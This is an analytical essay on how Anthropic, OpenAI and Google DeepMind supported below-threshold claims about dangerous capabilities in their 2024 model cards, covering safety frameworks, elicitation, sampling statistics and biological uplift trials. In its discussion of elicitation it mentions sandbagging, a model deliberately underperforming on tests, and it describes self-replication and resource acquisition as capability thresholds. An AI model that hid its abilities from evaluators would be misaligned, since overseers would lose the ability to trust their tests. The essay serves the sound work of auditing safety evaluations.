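# Dangerous-capability evidence in the 2024 model cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

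## Model cards, dangerous-capability tests and the first safety frameworks

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes the model's abilities, how they were tested and the safeguards around the product. OpenAI calls its versions system cards, and Google often puts the same material in a technical report. Most of a card covers matters such as benchmark scores, bias and intended uses. By 2024 the largest developers were also using their cards to report whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

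The reason was a new kind of company policy, the safety framework. In it, a developer names capabilities that would be dangerous if people misused them or if a model acted on its own, and states what it will do before it trains or releases a model that has them. The threshold is the capability level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it wrote that the models had advanced in biological knowledge, cyber-related knowledge and autonomy, but that the family "remains at AI Safety Level 2" (reprinted in AIwire, 2024). This is a below-threshold claim, meaning the developer states that its model has not reached the threshold.

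A developer can publish four things to support such a claim: the verdict (the conclusion itself), the method (how the developer ran the test), the result (what the model scored) and the decision rule (the score that would have changed the conclusion). With all four, a reader can redo the reasoning instead of taking the verdict on trust.

### Ability and refusal

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, whether or not it would do so in normal use. Some evaluations are question sets, for example on troubleshooting laboratory work. Others give the model tools and a task to complete. In a capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in hacking competitions, the model has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The most expensive evaluations use human volunteers to measure uplift, which is how much better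 people do at a task with the model than with an alternative such as internet search alone.

A refusal test measures whether the finished product turns down harmful requests, rather than what the model is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports both refusal and capability tests. To test refusals, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests into speech and checked whether the model's trained refusals carried over. The model scored 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio on avoiding unsafe output, and 0.89 and 0.91 on not refusing harmless requests. These scores don't measure how much the model knows about biological threats, which OpenAI tested separately. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with the internet, with GPT‑4o, or with a research-only version specially trained to answer risky questions directly. That version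 was a helpful-only model, meaning one without the training to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic (2023) argued in the first edition of its framework that the threshold should depend on a model's underlying knowledge and skill, with or without safety features, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train away its refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. Refusals can also mislead testers, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons scores low on it and may appear not to know the answer. Anthropic called this a false negative and said that developers must work to avoid it.

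That effort is more broadly called elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It often includes building a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Elicitation has no natural end point, and Anthropic conceded in the same document that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". So when a model fails a test, the result shows only what the testers could get out of it with the methods they tried. This is one reason to want a third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests the model. METR and Apollo Research, two research organisations, did this for GPT‑4o, and government AI safety institutes do similar work.

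Refusals still count for some purposes. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model that had crossed the threshold to go on sale only after experts had attacked the product with its safeguards on and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. OpenAI gave models one rating before safeguards and another after.

### The three frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It ranks risk in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous capability that are too unreliable, or too close to what a search engine offers, to matter much in practice. Anthropic put its then-current Claude 2 at this level. ASL-3 was the most relevant level in 2024. A model reached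 it if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, either immediately or after cheap further training, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model crossed that threshold, leaving a safety buffer between a positive test and real danger. A warning line is a test score that a developer sets in advance, below the threshold, to trigger closer review.

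The second edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. "ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards, whereas before it had also labelled models. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to say how large a buffer should be. It also replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case, written by its staff, that a model was far enough from each threshold. If staff could not make that case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. On paper this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also leaves outsiders with fewer fixed numbers to check. The stronger safeguards came into use in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard.

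OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, rates a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A High score before safeguards also required tighter security against theft of the model. Because High was the threshold that mattered for release, a Medium rating is still a claim that the model falls below it, and a Low rating is a stronger claim than release required. OpenAI described its estimates of where the levels should lie as speculative.

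Google DeepMind was the last of the three companies to announce a framework, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) on 17 May 2024. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to play a part in a given route to severe harm. The *Frontier Safety Framework* listed seven of them in four domains. The company planned "early warning evaluations" that a model should pass well before it reached a level, and a response plan once a model passed them, but did not specify what the plan would contain. The framework graded security and deployment measures by strength but did not assign a grade to any capability level. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, objected that the document was full of aims and never used the word "commit".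 That is accurate, although the critic found the planned details of testing reasonable.

All three companies tied new rounds of testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic set the interval at a fourfold increase, OpenAI at twofold and Google DeepMind at sixfold.

The thresholds themselves differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
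|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2023: substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks. October 2024: significant help to people with a basic science or engineering background | An expert can develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in the field can create a threat | Biology only: significant help to a non-expert with known threats, or to an expert with novel ones |
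| Cyberattack | 2023: part of the general misuse threshold. October 2024: no threshold, continuing assessment | The model develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or executes a whole operation from a detailed strategy | The model fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe ones |
| Acting and replicating alone | 2023: 50% success on listed tasks. October 2024: a checkpoint at software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Self-replication appears only at Critical | The model acquires resources and runs additional copies of itself on rented hardware |
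| AI research | October 2024: the model does the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or dramatically speeds up scaling | The model does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on production code, a significant step towards self-improvement | The model significantly accelerates research, for example tripling the pace of algorithmic progress; a second level is full automation |
| Persuasion | None | The model persuades as effectively as a "country-wide change agent" | None |

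Some of these thresholds are close to measurable. Anthropic put a number on "dramatic" acceleration. It estimated that computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a further factor of 3, for a combined gain of about 35-fold a year. The threshold is two years of such progress in one, or 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The weapons threshold has no number. It compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming funding, up to a year of work and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

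The gaps in the table limit what each company could claim. After October 2024 Anthropic could report test results on hacking, but it had no cyber threshold to compare them with. It left out persuasion because it considered the capability too poorly understood to make a commitment about it. Google DeepMind kept chemical, radiological and nuclear risks outside its framework but said it already tested for them. A model able to replicate itself would have crossed Anthropic's 2023 threshold or Google DeepMind's, whereas OpenAI rated the same ability on a scale that ran up to Critical.

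### What the companies promised to publish

In 2023 Anthropic committed to publishing model cards for significant new models and to sharing evaluation results after deployment "where possible", in the card or later. In the 2024 edition of its framework, it promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports with sensitive details removed. These are the internal documents in which it argues that a model is far enough from each threshold. It also said it would, where possible, describe the results that would show a model was no longer safe to store under ASL-2. That commitment is the closest thing in the three frameworks to a promise to publish the decision rule.

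OpenAI promised to keep a regularly updated scorecard, document reports and decisions for its board and staff, and have independent auditors check the evaluations, but it did not promise to publish any of this. When it released the GPT‑4o card, it pointed to the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023. Google DeepMind did not promise to publish results either. It wrote that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent testers. Either company could therefore publish a document with little detail without breaking its framework. Anthropic had set itself a standard that outsiders could hold it to, though the qualifier "where possible" left it a lot of room.

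### The 2024 releases

| Announced in 2024 | Model | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 technical report |
| 4 March | Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | Claude 3 model card |
| 13 May | GPT‑4o | GPT‑4o system card, 8 August |
| 14 May | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 technical report, extended |
| 20 June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Addendum to the Claude 3 model card |
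| 18 July | GPT‑4o mini | No card of its own |
| 12 September | o1-preview and o1-mini | o1 system card |
| 22 October | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Second addendum to the Claude 3 model card |
| 5 December | o1 | New edition of the o1 system card |
| 11 December | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | No card or technical report in 2024 |

Only some of these models had their own document. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) was the base for a year of releases. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* justified its shorter format by calling the model an evolution of the Claude 3 family, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the previous flagship, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released the October upgrades one week after the second edition of its policy took effect. OpenAI published the GPT‑4o card almost three months after it released the model.

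Dragan and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they aimed to have Google's framework "fully implemented by early 2025", and the framework document describes the first version as a pilot. Google had already announced both Gemini 1.5 models by that May, so it cannot have launched them under the framework. In the same post, Dragan and colleagues claimed that the whole generation of models fell below the thresholds, writing that the risks in question were "beyond the reach of present-day models". As evidence, they cited a separate research paper in which Google DeepMind's safety team had tried out an evaluation suite on the company's models.

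It is less clear whether Google DeepMind first applied the framework to Gemini 2.0 Flash before or after the model's release in December 2024, shortly before the target date. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February with the second version, says that the company had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating "frontier models such as Gemini 2.0", but gives no starting date. The company published no test results in 2024 that would settle the question.

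## What a below-threshold claim has to establish

A developer that places its model below a threshold infers from the model's failures on tests that it lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers who write about safety cases call this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for AI. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, illustrated by reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond (deference). An inability argument relies only on the model's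 weakness, so it should hold without any safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers already relied on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. They wrote one out for cyberattacks, splitting the overall claim into smaller ones until each was specific enough to test. For a framework with warning lines, the argument comes down to five premises:

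1. The tests cover the ways in which the model could contribute to severe harm.
2. The model that the developer tested was at least as capable as the one it released.
3. The testers drew out enough of the model's ability for the score to reflect it.
4. The score fell below a warning line that the developer had set beforehand.
5. That line lies far enough below the threshold.

If any of these is false, the tests do not support the conclusion. The model may still be below the threshold, but the reader needs another reason to believe it.

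In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the conclusion but judged that the published evidence did not establish it. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest likelihood that staff could choose was "<50% chance". Even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0 to 50%. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

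### The premises one by one

Nobody can safely test whether a model will help build a real biological weapon, so developers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model could do if it could do the dangerous one. Failing a proxy task is informative only if the harmful act requires the skill being tested. If the proxy is harder than the real task, or the real task can be done without that skill, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

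Goemans and colleagues start from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with the rest. In the example, the developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise the non-expert's results on capture-the-flag tasks to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". This requires finding out how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, ideally by experiment.

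They also list what could make each step fail. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list may be incomplete. Commercial pressure gives testers a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. No list can include wholly new kinds of attack, and for those they could suggest only watching for them after release and being ready to take the model offline.

The second premise is that the tested model was at least as capable as the released one. Developers test while they are still training, so a model may gain ability after the last test, and the score would then describe a weaker model than the one released. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, that it tested several versions of Claude 3 Opus, including one very close to the final release. It used a version that refused less than the released model, and it classified all three Claude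 3 models on the results for Opus, the largest.

The same problem continues after release, because developers keep improving their models and users build new tools around them. Clymer and colleagues include a separate step in the argument to show that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that Anthropic re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for better fine-tuning. Re-testing helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can keep modifying their own copy.

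How much elicitation the third premise requires depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues argue that limited elicitation may be enough for risks from unsophisticated attackers, whereas a state might have private data on software vulnerabilities that it could use to train the model further. They distinguish ordinary lack of effort from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and they thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

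Weak elicitation can greatly lower a score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch about reports from 2025, describes how other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The author thought Meta's tests had failed to show that its model wasn't dangerous, but did not think that it actually was.

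A developer has to set the warning line before it sees the score, since otherwise it can always draw the line just above whatever the model achieved. Anthropic gave a similar reason for specifying results in advance, saying that clear commitments help prevent commercial pressure from loosening the standard. It accepted that the numbers might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". Crude numbers still seem worth having, because outsiders can check them, which they can't do with an unstated judgement.

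The last premise connects the warning line, which Anthropic called the yellow line, to the threshold, which it called the red line. An Anthropic staff member explained in a comment under the *Reflections* post that the company designs yellow-line tests to be easier to run, and so that a model that fails them would also fail the red-line tests. One method is to leave out an awkward step of a task. If a model passes a yellow-line test, Anthropic must pause training and deployment until it has stronger safeguards or new tests put the model below the red line.

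It is hard to tell how far apart the warning line and the capability threshold were in 2024. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3 card that its evaluation thresholds included "additional margin" because elicitation could still improve, but it did not say how large the margin was. Its 2023 policy set the autonomy threshold at 50% success on a list of tasks. The warning line in the card was also half of the tasks, so the margin had to come from something else, such as the easier versions that Anthropic used for some tasks.

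Whatever its size, the margin has to allow for unlucky sampling, weak elicitation, better scaffolds that appear after release and improvements between one round of tests and the next. A margin wide enough for one of these may be too narrow for all of them together. Anthropic also relied on the margin in case a claim turned out to be wrong. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant clause of the policy's first edition. If a model already on sale proved able to pass the tests after all, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers, but it expected the safety buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

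### What a reader can check

Outsiders can examine these premises only if the developer publishes enough. Here is an invented card entry that contains all four parts, the verdict, the method, the result and the decision rule:

> We gave a helpful-only version of the model a command line and ten attempts at each of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. It solved 6 of them at least once. If it had solved 12 or more, we would have treated it as possibly above our cyber threshold. We conclude that it is below the threshold.

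| Part | In the invented entry | What a reader can check with it | What happens if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Below the cyber threshold | Which safeguards the framework requires | The reader has scores but no conclusion to hold the developer to |
| Method | Helpful-only version, command line, 40 tasks, ten attempts each | Whether refusals or missing tools could have lowered the score | A score of 6 may reflect a weak model or a poor test |
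| Result | 6 tasks solved | How close the model came, and how fast successive models are improving | The score could be 0 or 11, and the verdict would read the same |
| Decision rule | Closer scrutiny at 12 | Whether the verdict follows from the score | The reader cannot tell whether 6 is reassuring, or whether any score would have changed the outcome |

When a model card reports a result alongside its verdict, readers have to guess what the number means unless the card also gives a decision rule. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from OpenAI, which ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. One of those models, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the tasks, and OpenAI did not state what score would have been sufficient.

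Publishing all four parts lets a reader find the weak points in the argument, but doesn't remove them. A reader can confirm that 6 is less than 12, but not that a model scoring 12 would still be safe. To show that, the developer has to explain where the 12 came from, for example by reporting how many of the tasks a novice and a professional solve. The tasks must also be representative, which a reader can't check because the entry lists none of them.

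### How much a run of failures can show

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a test score is a sample. If a model's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the autonomy evaluation for Claude 3, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it set the warning line at passing half or more of the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task fails all ten attempts 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and with only five attempts it fails them all 59% of the time. Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten attempts, when the model kept failing to make meaningful progress or when further trials seemed unnecessary.

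The calculation also works in reverse, from an observed run of failures to the success rates that remain plausible. After *n* straight failures, the usual 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which a run that long would still happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true success rate is 10% | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
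|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. To rule out a success rate of 10% or higher at the same confidence level, a developer needs 29 failures in a row.

The same uncertainty affects the warning line. The Claude 3 card lists five tasks, and the model had to pass three to cross the line. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10% on three of the tasks and no chance on the other two. It would pass each of the three with probability 65%, and would pass all three, and so cross the line, with probability 28%. A model with a 10% success rate on all five tasks would cross the line 77% of the time.

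This problem is less serious than it looks, because one success in ten is already a low bar. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes Anthropic's reason for choosing it, which is that a model that passes a task 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to a much higher rate. The test rarely misses stronger models, since a model with a true success rate of 30% fails all ten attempts only 3% of the time. The record of each attempt also shows how far the model got. Ten failures at the first step are better evidence of inability than ten at the last step, although the formula treats them alike.

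The number of attempts also changes what a score means. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. According to the same post, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. A warning line is meaningful only if the developer counts attempts the same way for the line and the score.

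Pooling failures from different tasks gives a tighter bound, but only on the average success rate across those tasks. Five tasks with ten failures each make 50 straight failures, which give an upper bound of about 6% on the average. The model could still succeed 25% of the time at one task and never at the other four, because its average would be 5%. If that one task is the step attackers find hardest, the average is the wrong measure.

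Pooled attempts are even weaker evidence about tasks outside the set. Repeated attempts at one task tend to fail for the same reason, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. For estimating the share of such tasks the model can do at all, the sample size is closer to five than to 50. If the model fails all five, the upper bound on that share is 45%. That bound holds only if the five are a random sample of the relevant tasks, and developers choose theirs by hand.

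### Whether tests can show that an ability is absent

More attempts reduce error from chance, but not error from faulty testing. A hundred runs with the same faulty tool can all fail for the same reason. Critics can therefore object that no amount of testing proves that a model lacks an ability. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove that the ability is missing.

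Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that there is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. If so, "absent" has no sharp meaning, and a developer has to state how much extra work it assumes an attacker will do. Anthropic's 2023 policy set this limit at 1% of the original training cost.

A below-threshold claim doesn't need to be a proof. Nobody has proved that GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI language model, could not help cause a catastrophe, yet Clymer and colleagues are comfortable calling it unlikely. GPT-2 is so far from having the necessary abilities that no plausible improvement in prompting would close the gap. They suggest measuring this gap by testing a model on components and easier versions of the dangerous task, and recording the hardest one it completes. Repeating the tests with better methods then shows how fast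 the gap is shrinking.

On this view, the developer should state the claim with a degree of confidence. Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they propose attaching probabilities instead. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, it can be only 77% sure that all of them hold. At 99% each, the figure is 95%. The model is more likely to be safe than these figures suggest, since it can be harmless even if the argument is faulty. However, the premises are probably not independent, because a team that underestimates its model may choose the wrong tasks, stop eliciting too early and set too narrow a margin.

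The reply is convincing for weak models that are far below the threshold, provided the developer publishes enough to show it. It is less convincing as models approach the threshold, because small errors in elicitation or sampling can then change the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as potentially strong evidence, but say they scale badly to more powerful systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects inability arguments to support only early safety cases. If capabilities keep growing, models will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will have to argue that their safeguards prevent the harm.

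## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons

In 2024, developers tested for weapons risk mainly by putting some sets of questions to the model alone and others to volunteers in uplift trials. Neither method involves laboratory work, so both depend on the assumption that a model that improves someone's written answers would also improve their ability to make a weapon.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but every weapons test in the Claude 3 and GPT‑4o cards is biological. The cards therefore contain no test results to support a claim that the models were below the risk thresholds in the other three areas. By May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included entries on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks.

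### OpenAI's early trial of GPT‑4

OpenAI developed its method on an older model, GPT‑4. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT‑4, which made four groups of 25. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT‑4.

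Access to GPT‑4 raised mean accuracy scores by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Mean completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. People with GPT‑4 were no faster. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, a standard precaution because running many tests makes chance differences more likely. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

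A trial with 25 people per arm can miss substantial effects. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, and correcting for multiple comparisons increases this minimum. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have detected only very large effects. It also argued that conventional statistics are poorly suited to this problem because they guard against false alarms, when missing a real danger would be the more serious mistake.

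Parts of the design probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The experts had a version of GPT‑4 that did not refuse, but the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. By one of OpenAI's counts, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. Nobody could use GPT‑4 with browsing or data-analysis tools, and some participants who had access to the model never used it. The completeness scores, however, may overstate the effect, because GPT‑4 writes long answers and people who search the web do not always write down everything they find.

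OpenAI had not set a score that would count as dangerous, so it tried 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT‑4 than without it on almost every question, though again the differences were not significant. OpenAI concluded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would matter. It also found dangerous material easier to locate online than it expected, and took this as a sign that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise, which would mean that a trial of access to information does not test the main obstacle.

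### Claude 3

Anthropic set numerical warning thresholds in advance. *Model Card Claude 3* gives one for people using the model and another for the model alone. People below expert level would cross the first if their accuracy on advanced weapons-relevant questions rose by more than 25% with the model, compared with using Google alone. The model would cross the second if it improved by 25% over its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on either of two question sets, one on harmful biological knowledge and one on viral design. Anthropic set both thresholds fairly low because the experts it consulted thought a strict pass mark was hard to define. Crossing either would have led to discussions with specialists and a close reading of the transcripts.

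Anthropic did not specify whether it meant percentage points or relative gains, which leaves some doubt about the thresholds. If people with Google answered 40% of the questions correctly, a gain of 25 percentage points would raise their score to 65%, while a relative gain of 25% would raise it to 50%.

Claude 3 crossed neither threshold. People who used it without safeguards were faster than those who used internet search, and Anthropic described their gain in accuracy as "minor". People who used it with safeguards matched the search group in both speed and accuracy. The model card doesn't report any group's accuracy, the number of participants or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether "minor" means 3% or 20%, or how sure Anthropic could be that the true gain was below 25%.

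The missing group size could matter as much as the missing score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, a year later, used groups of 8 to 10 people. If the Claude 3 groups had ten people each and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 14 points. A measured gain of 12 points would then be compatible with a true gain of 26, which is above the threshold if the threshold is read in percentage points. With 50 people per group, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same measurement would put the true gain safely below the threshold.

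The tests of the model alone gave mixed results. Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice set, though by less than the 25% that would have triggered a review. It scored worse than Claude 2.1 on experimental questions about biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testing might not have drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic also ran four public sets of medical and biological questions as background, not as warning tests. Opus gained up to about 10% over Claude 2.1 on these sets but scored lower on two of them.

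Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, because it weakens the company's own case. One of the two warning sets was on viral design, and the descriptions suggest that the design questions Opus did badly on included that set. If so, Opus scored below the threshold on a test that Anthropic suspected of understating the model's ability, and the result would be little evidence that the model lacks that ability.

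A threshold set relative to an earlier model can also miss small gains that add up over several releases. A model family could go from 30% to 50% to 70% in two releases without ever rising by 25 points in one step. The threshold works over several generations only if the developer keeps comparing new models with the same old one or switches to a fixed score.

### GPT‑4o

For GPT‑4o, OpenAI kept the five stages and again worked with Gryphon Scientific. It corrected one flaw of the January trial by also giving some novices a helpful-only version, so refusals no longer held back every novice with access to a model. OpenAI published the pass rates in a plot, but the accompanying text does not include group sizes or confidence intervals. OpenAI rated the risk Low.

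In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, discusses the plotted values. By his reading, novices with GPT‑4o's help passed 50–70% of the time, more often than experts with only the internet (30–50%) or novices with only the internet (20–30%).

This is a large effect for a risk that OpenAI rated Low. In OpenAI's framework, Medium concerns help to experts and High concerns help to people with only basic training, so a gain this large among novices is relevant to High. The Low rating could still be right, since OpenAI had written in January that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. But the pass rates could have justified the rating only if OpenAI had in mind a pass rate above 70% that would have changed its decision. OpenAI did not publish such a threshold, although in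 the same card it mentions thresholds registered in advance for its persuasion tests.

OpenAI also tested GPT‑4o alone on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out. It scored 69% on consensus@10, which uses the model's most common answer from ten attempts. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

| | GPT‑4 (January) | Claude 3 (March) | GPT‑4o (August) |
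|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 experts and 50 students | People below expert level, number not given | Experts and novices, numbers not in the text |
| Compared with | Internet alone | Google alone | Internet |
| Model version | No refusals for experts, ordinary version for students | With and without safeguards | With and without refusals |
| Result | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 | "Minor uplift" | Pass rates in a plot |
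| Statistical uncertainty | Significance tests | None given | None in the text |
| Score that would have changed the verdict | None | Gain of more than 25% triggers a review | None |

Readers cannot check that either Anthropic's or OpenAI's results were below a warning threshold, because Anthropic published its threshold but not the score, and OpenAI published only its scores.

### Gemini

Google tested its models by questioning them directly. *Gemini* (2023) reports that, for the first generation, human evaluators assessed the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each of biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google also used multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. For chemistry, it used more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards, which it graded without human raters. Google ran this chemical test even though the framework it later published had no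 chemical threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had thresholds that covered chemical weapons but reported no chemical test for Claude 3 or GPT‑4o.

The method had changed little by 2025. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes the same mixture of open-ended and multiple-choice questions, still with no open-ended chemistry questions in its internal tests. It also says it reused prompts from previous models. Google probably tested Gemini 1.5, which came between the two, with much the same questions.

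Tests of this kind measure what a model knows and how readily it explains it. They can't measure uplift, because nobody attempts the questions without the model. Google's biological threshold depends on whether a model significantly helps a non-expert or an expert, so someone still has to judge how much a good answer would add to what that person could find elsewhere.

Google compared its findings for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a Critical Capability Level and concluded that the model had not reached it, even though the model's technical answers were accurate and detailed enough to potentially lower some barriers for attackers with few resources. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before the framework that defines these levels existed, so Google could not make this comparison at launch.

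### o1-preview and the Medium rating

In September 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a month after it had rated GPT‑4o Low. Righetti attributes the change to the finding that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google search to trained experts planning an attack. This finding fits OpenAI's definition of Medium risk, which covers models that make existing experts better able to create a known threat. The new rating had little consequence for OpenAI, because only a High rating would have held up the release.

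OpenAI ruled out a High rating by arguing that o1-preview could not give a novice meaningful help, because creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. It was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but released the model before it had results to report and used three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti collected the scores below, taking the expert figures from FutureHouse, the research organisation that wrote ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

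| Test | GPT‑4o | Near-final o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding faults in laboratory procedures | 57% | 74.5% (final version 81%) | About 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon's tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | None published |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning multi-step work with DNA | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. A test that meets both conditions supports OpenAI's claim. ProtocolQA plausibly meets the first, but o1-preview did as well on it as experts using Google. OpenAI did not mention the expert score in its card.

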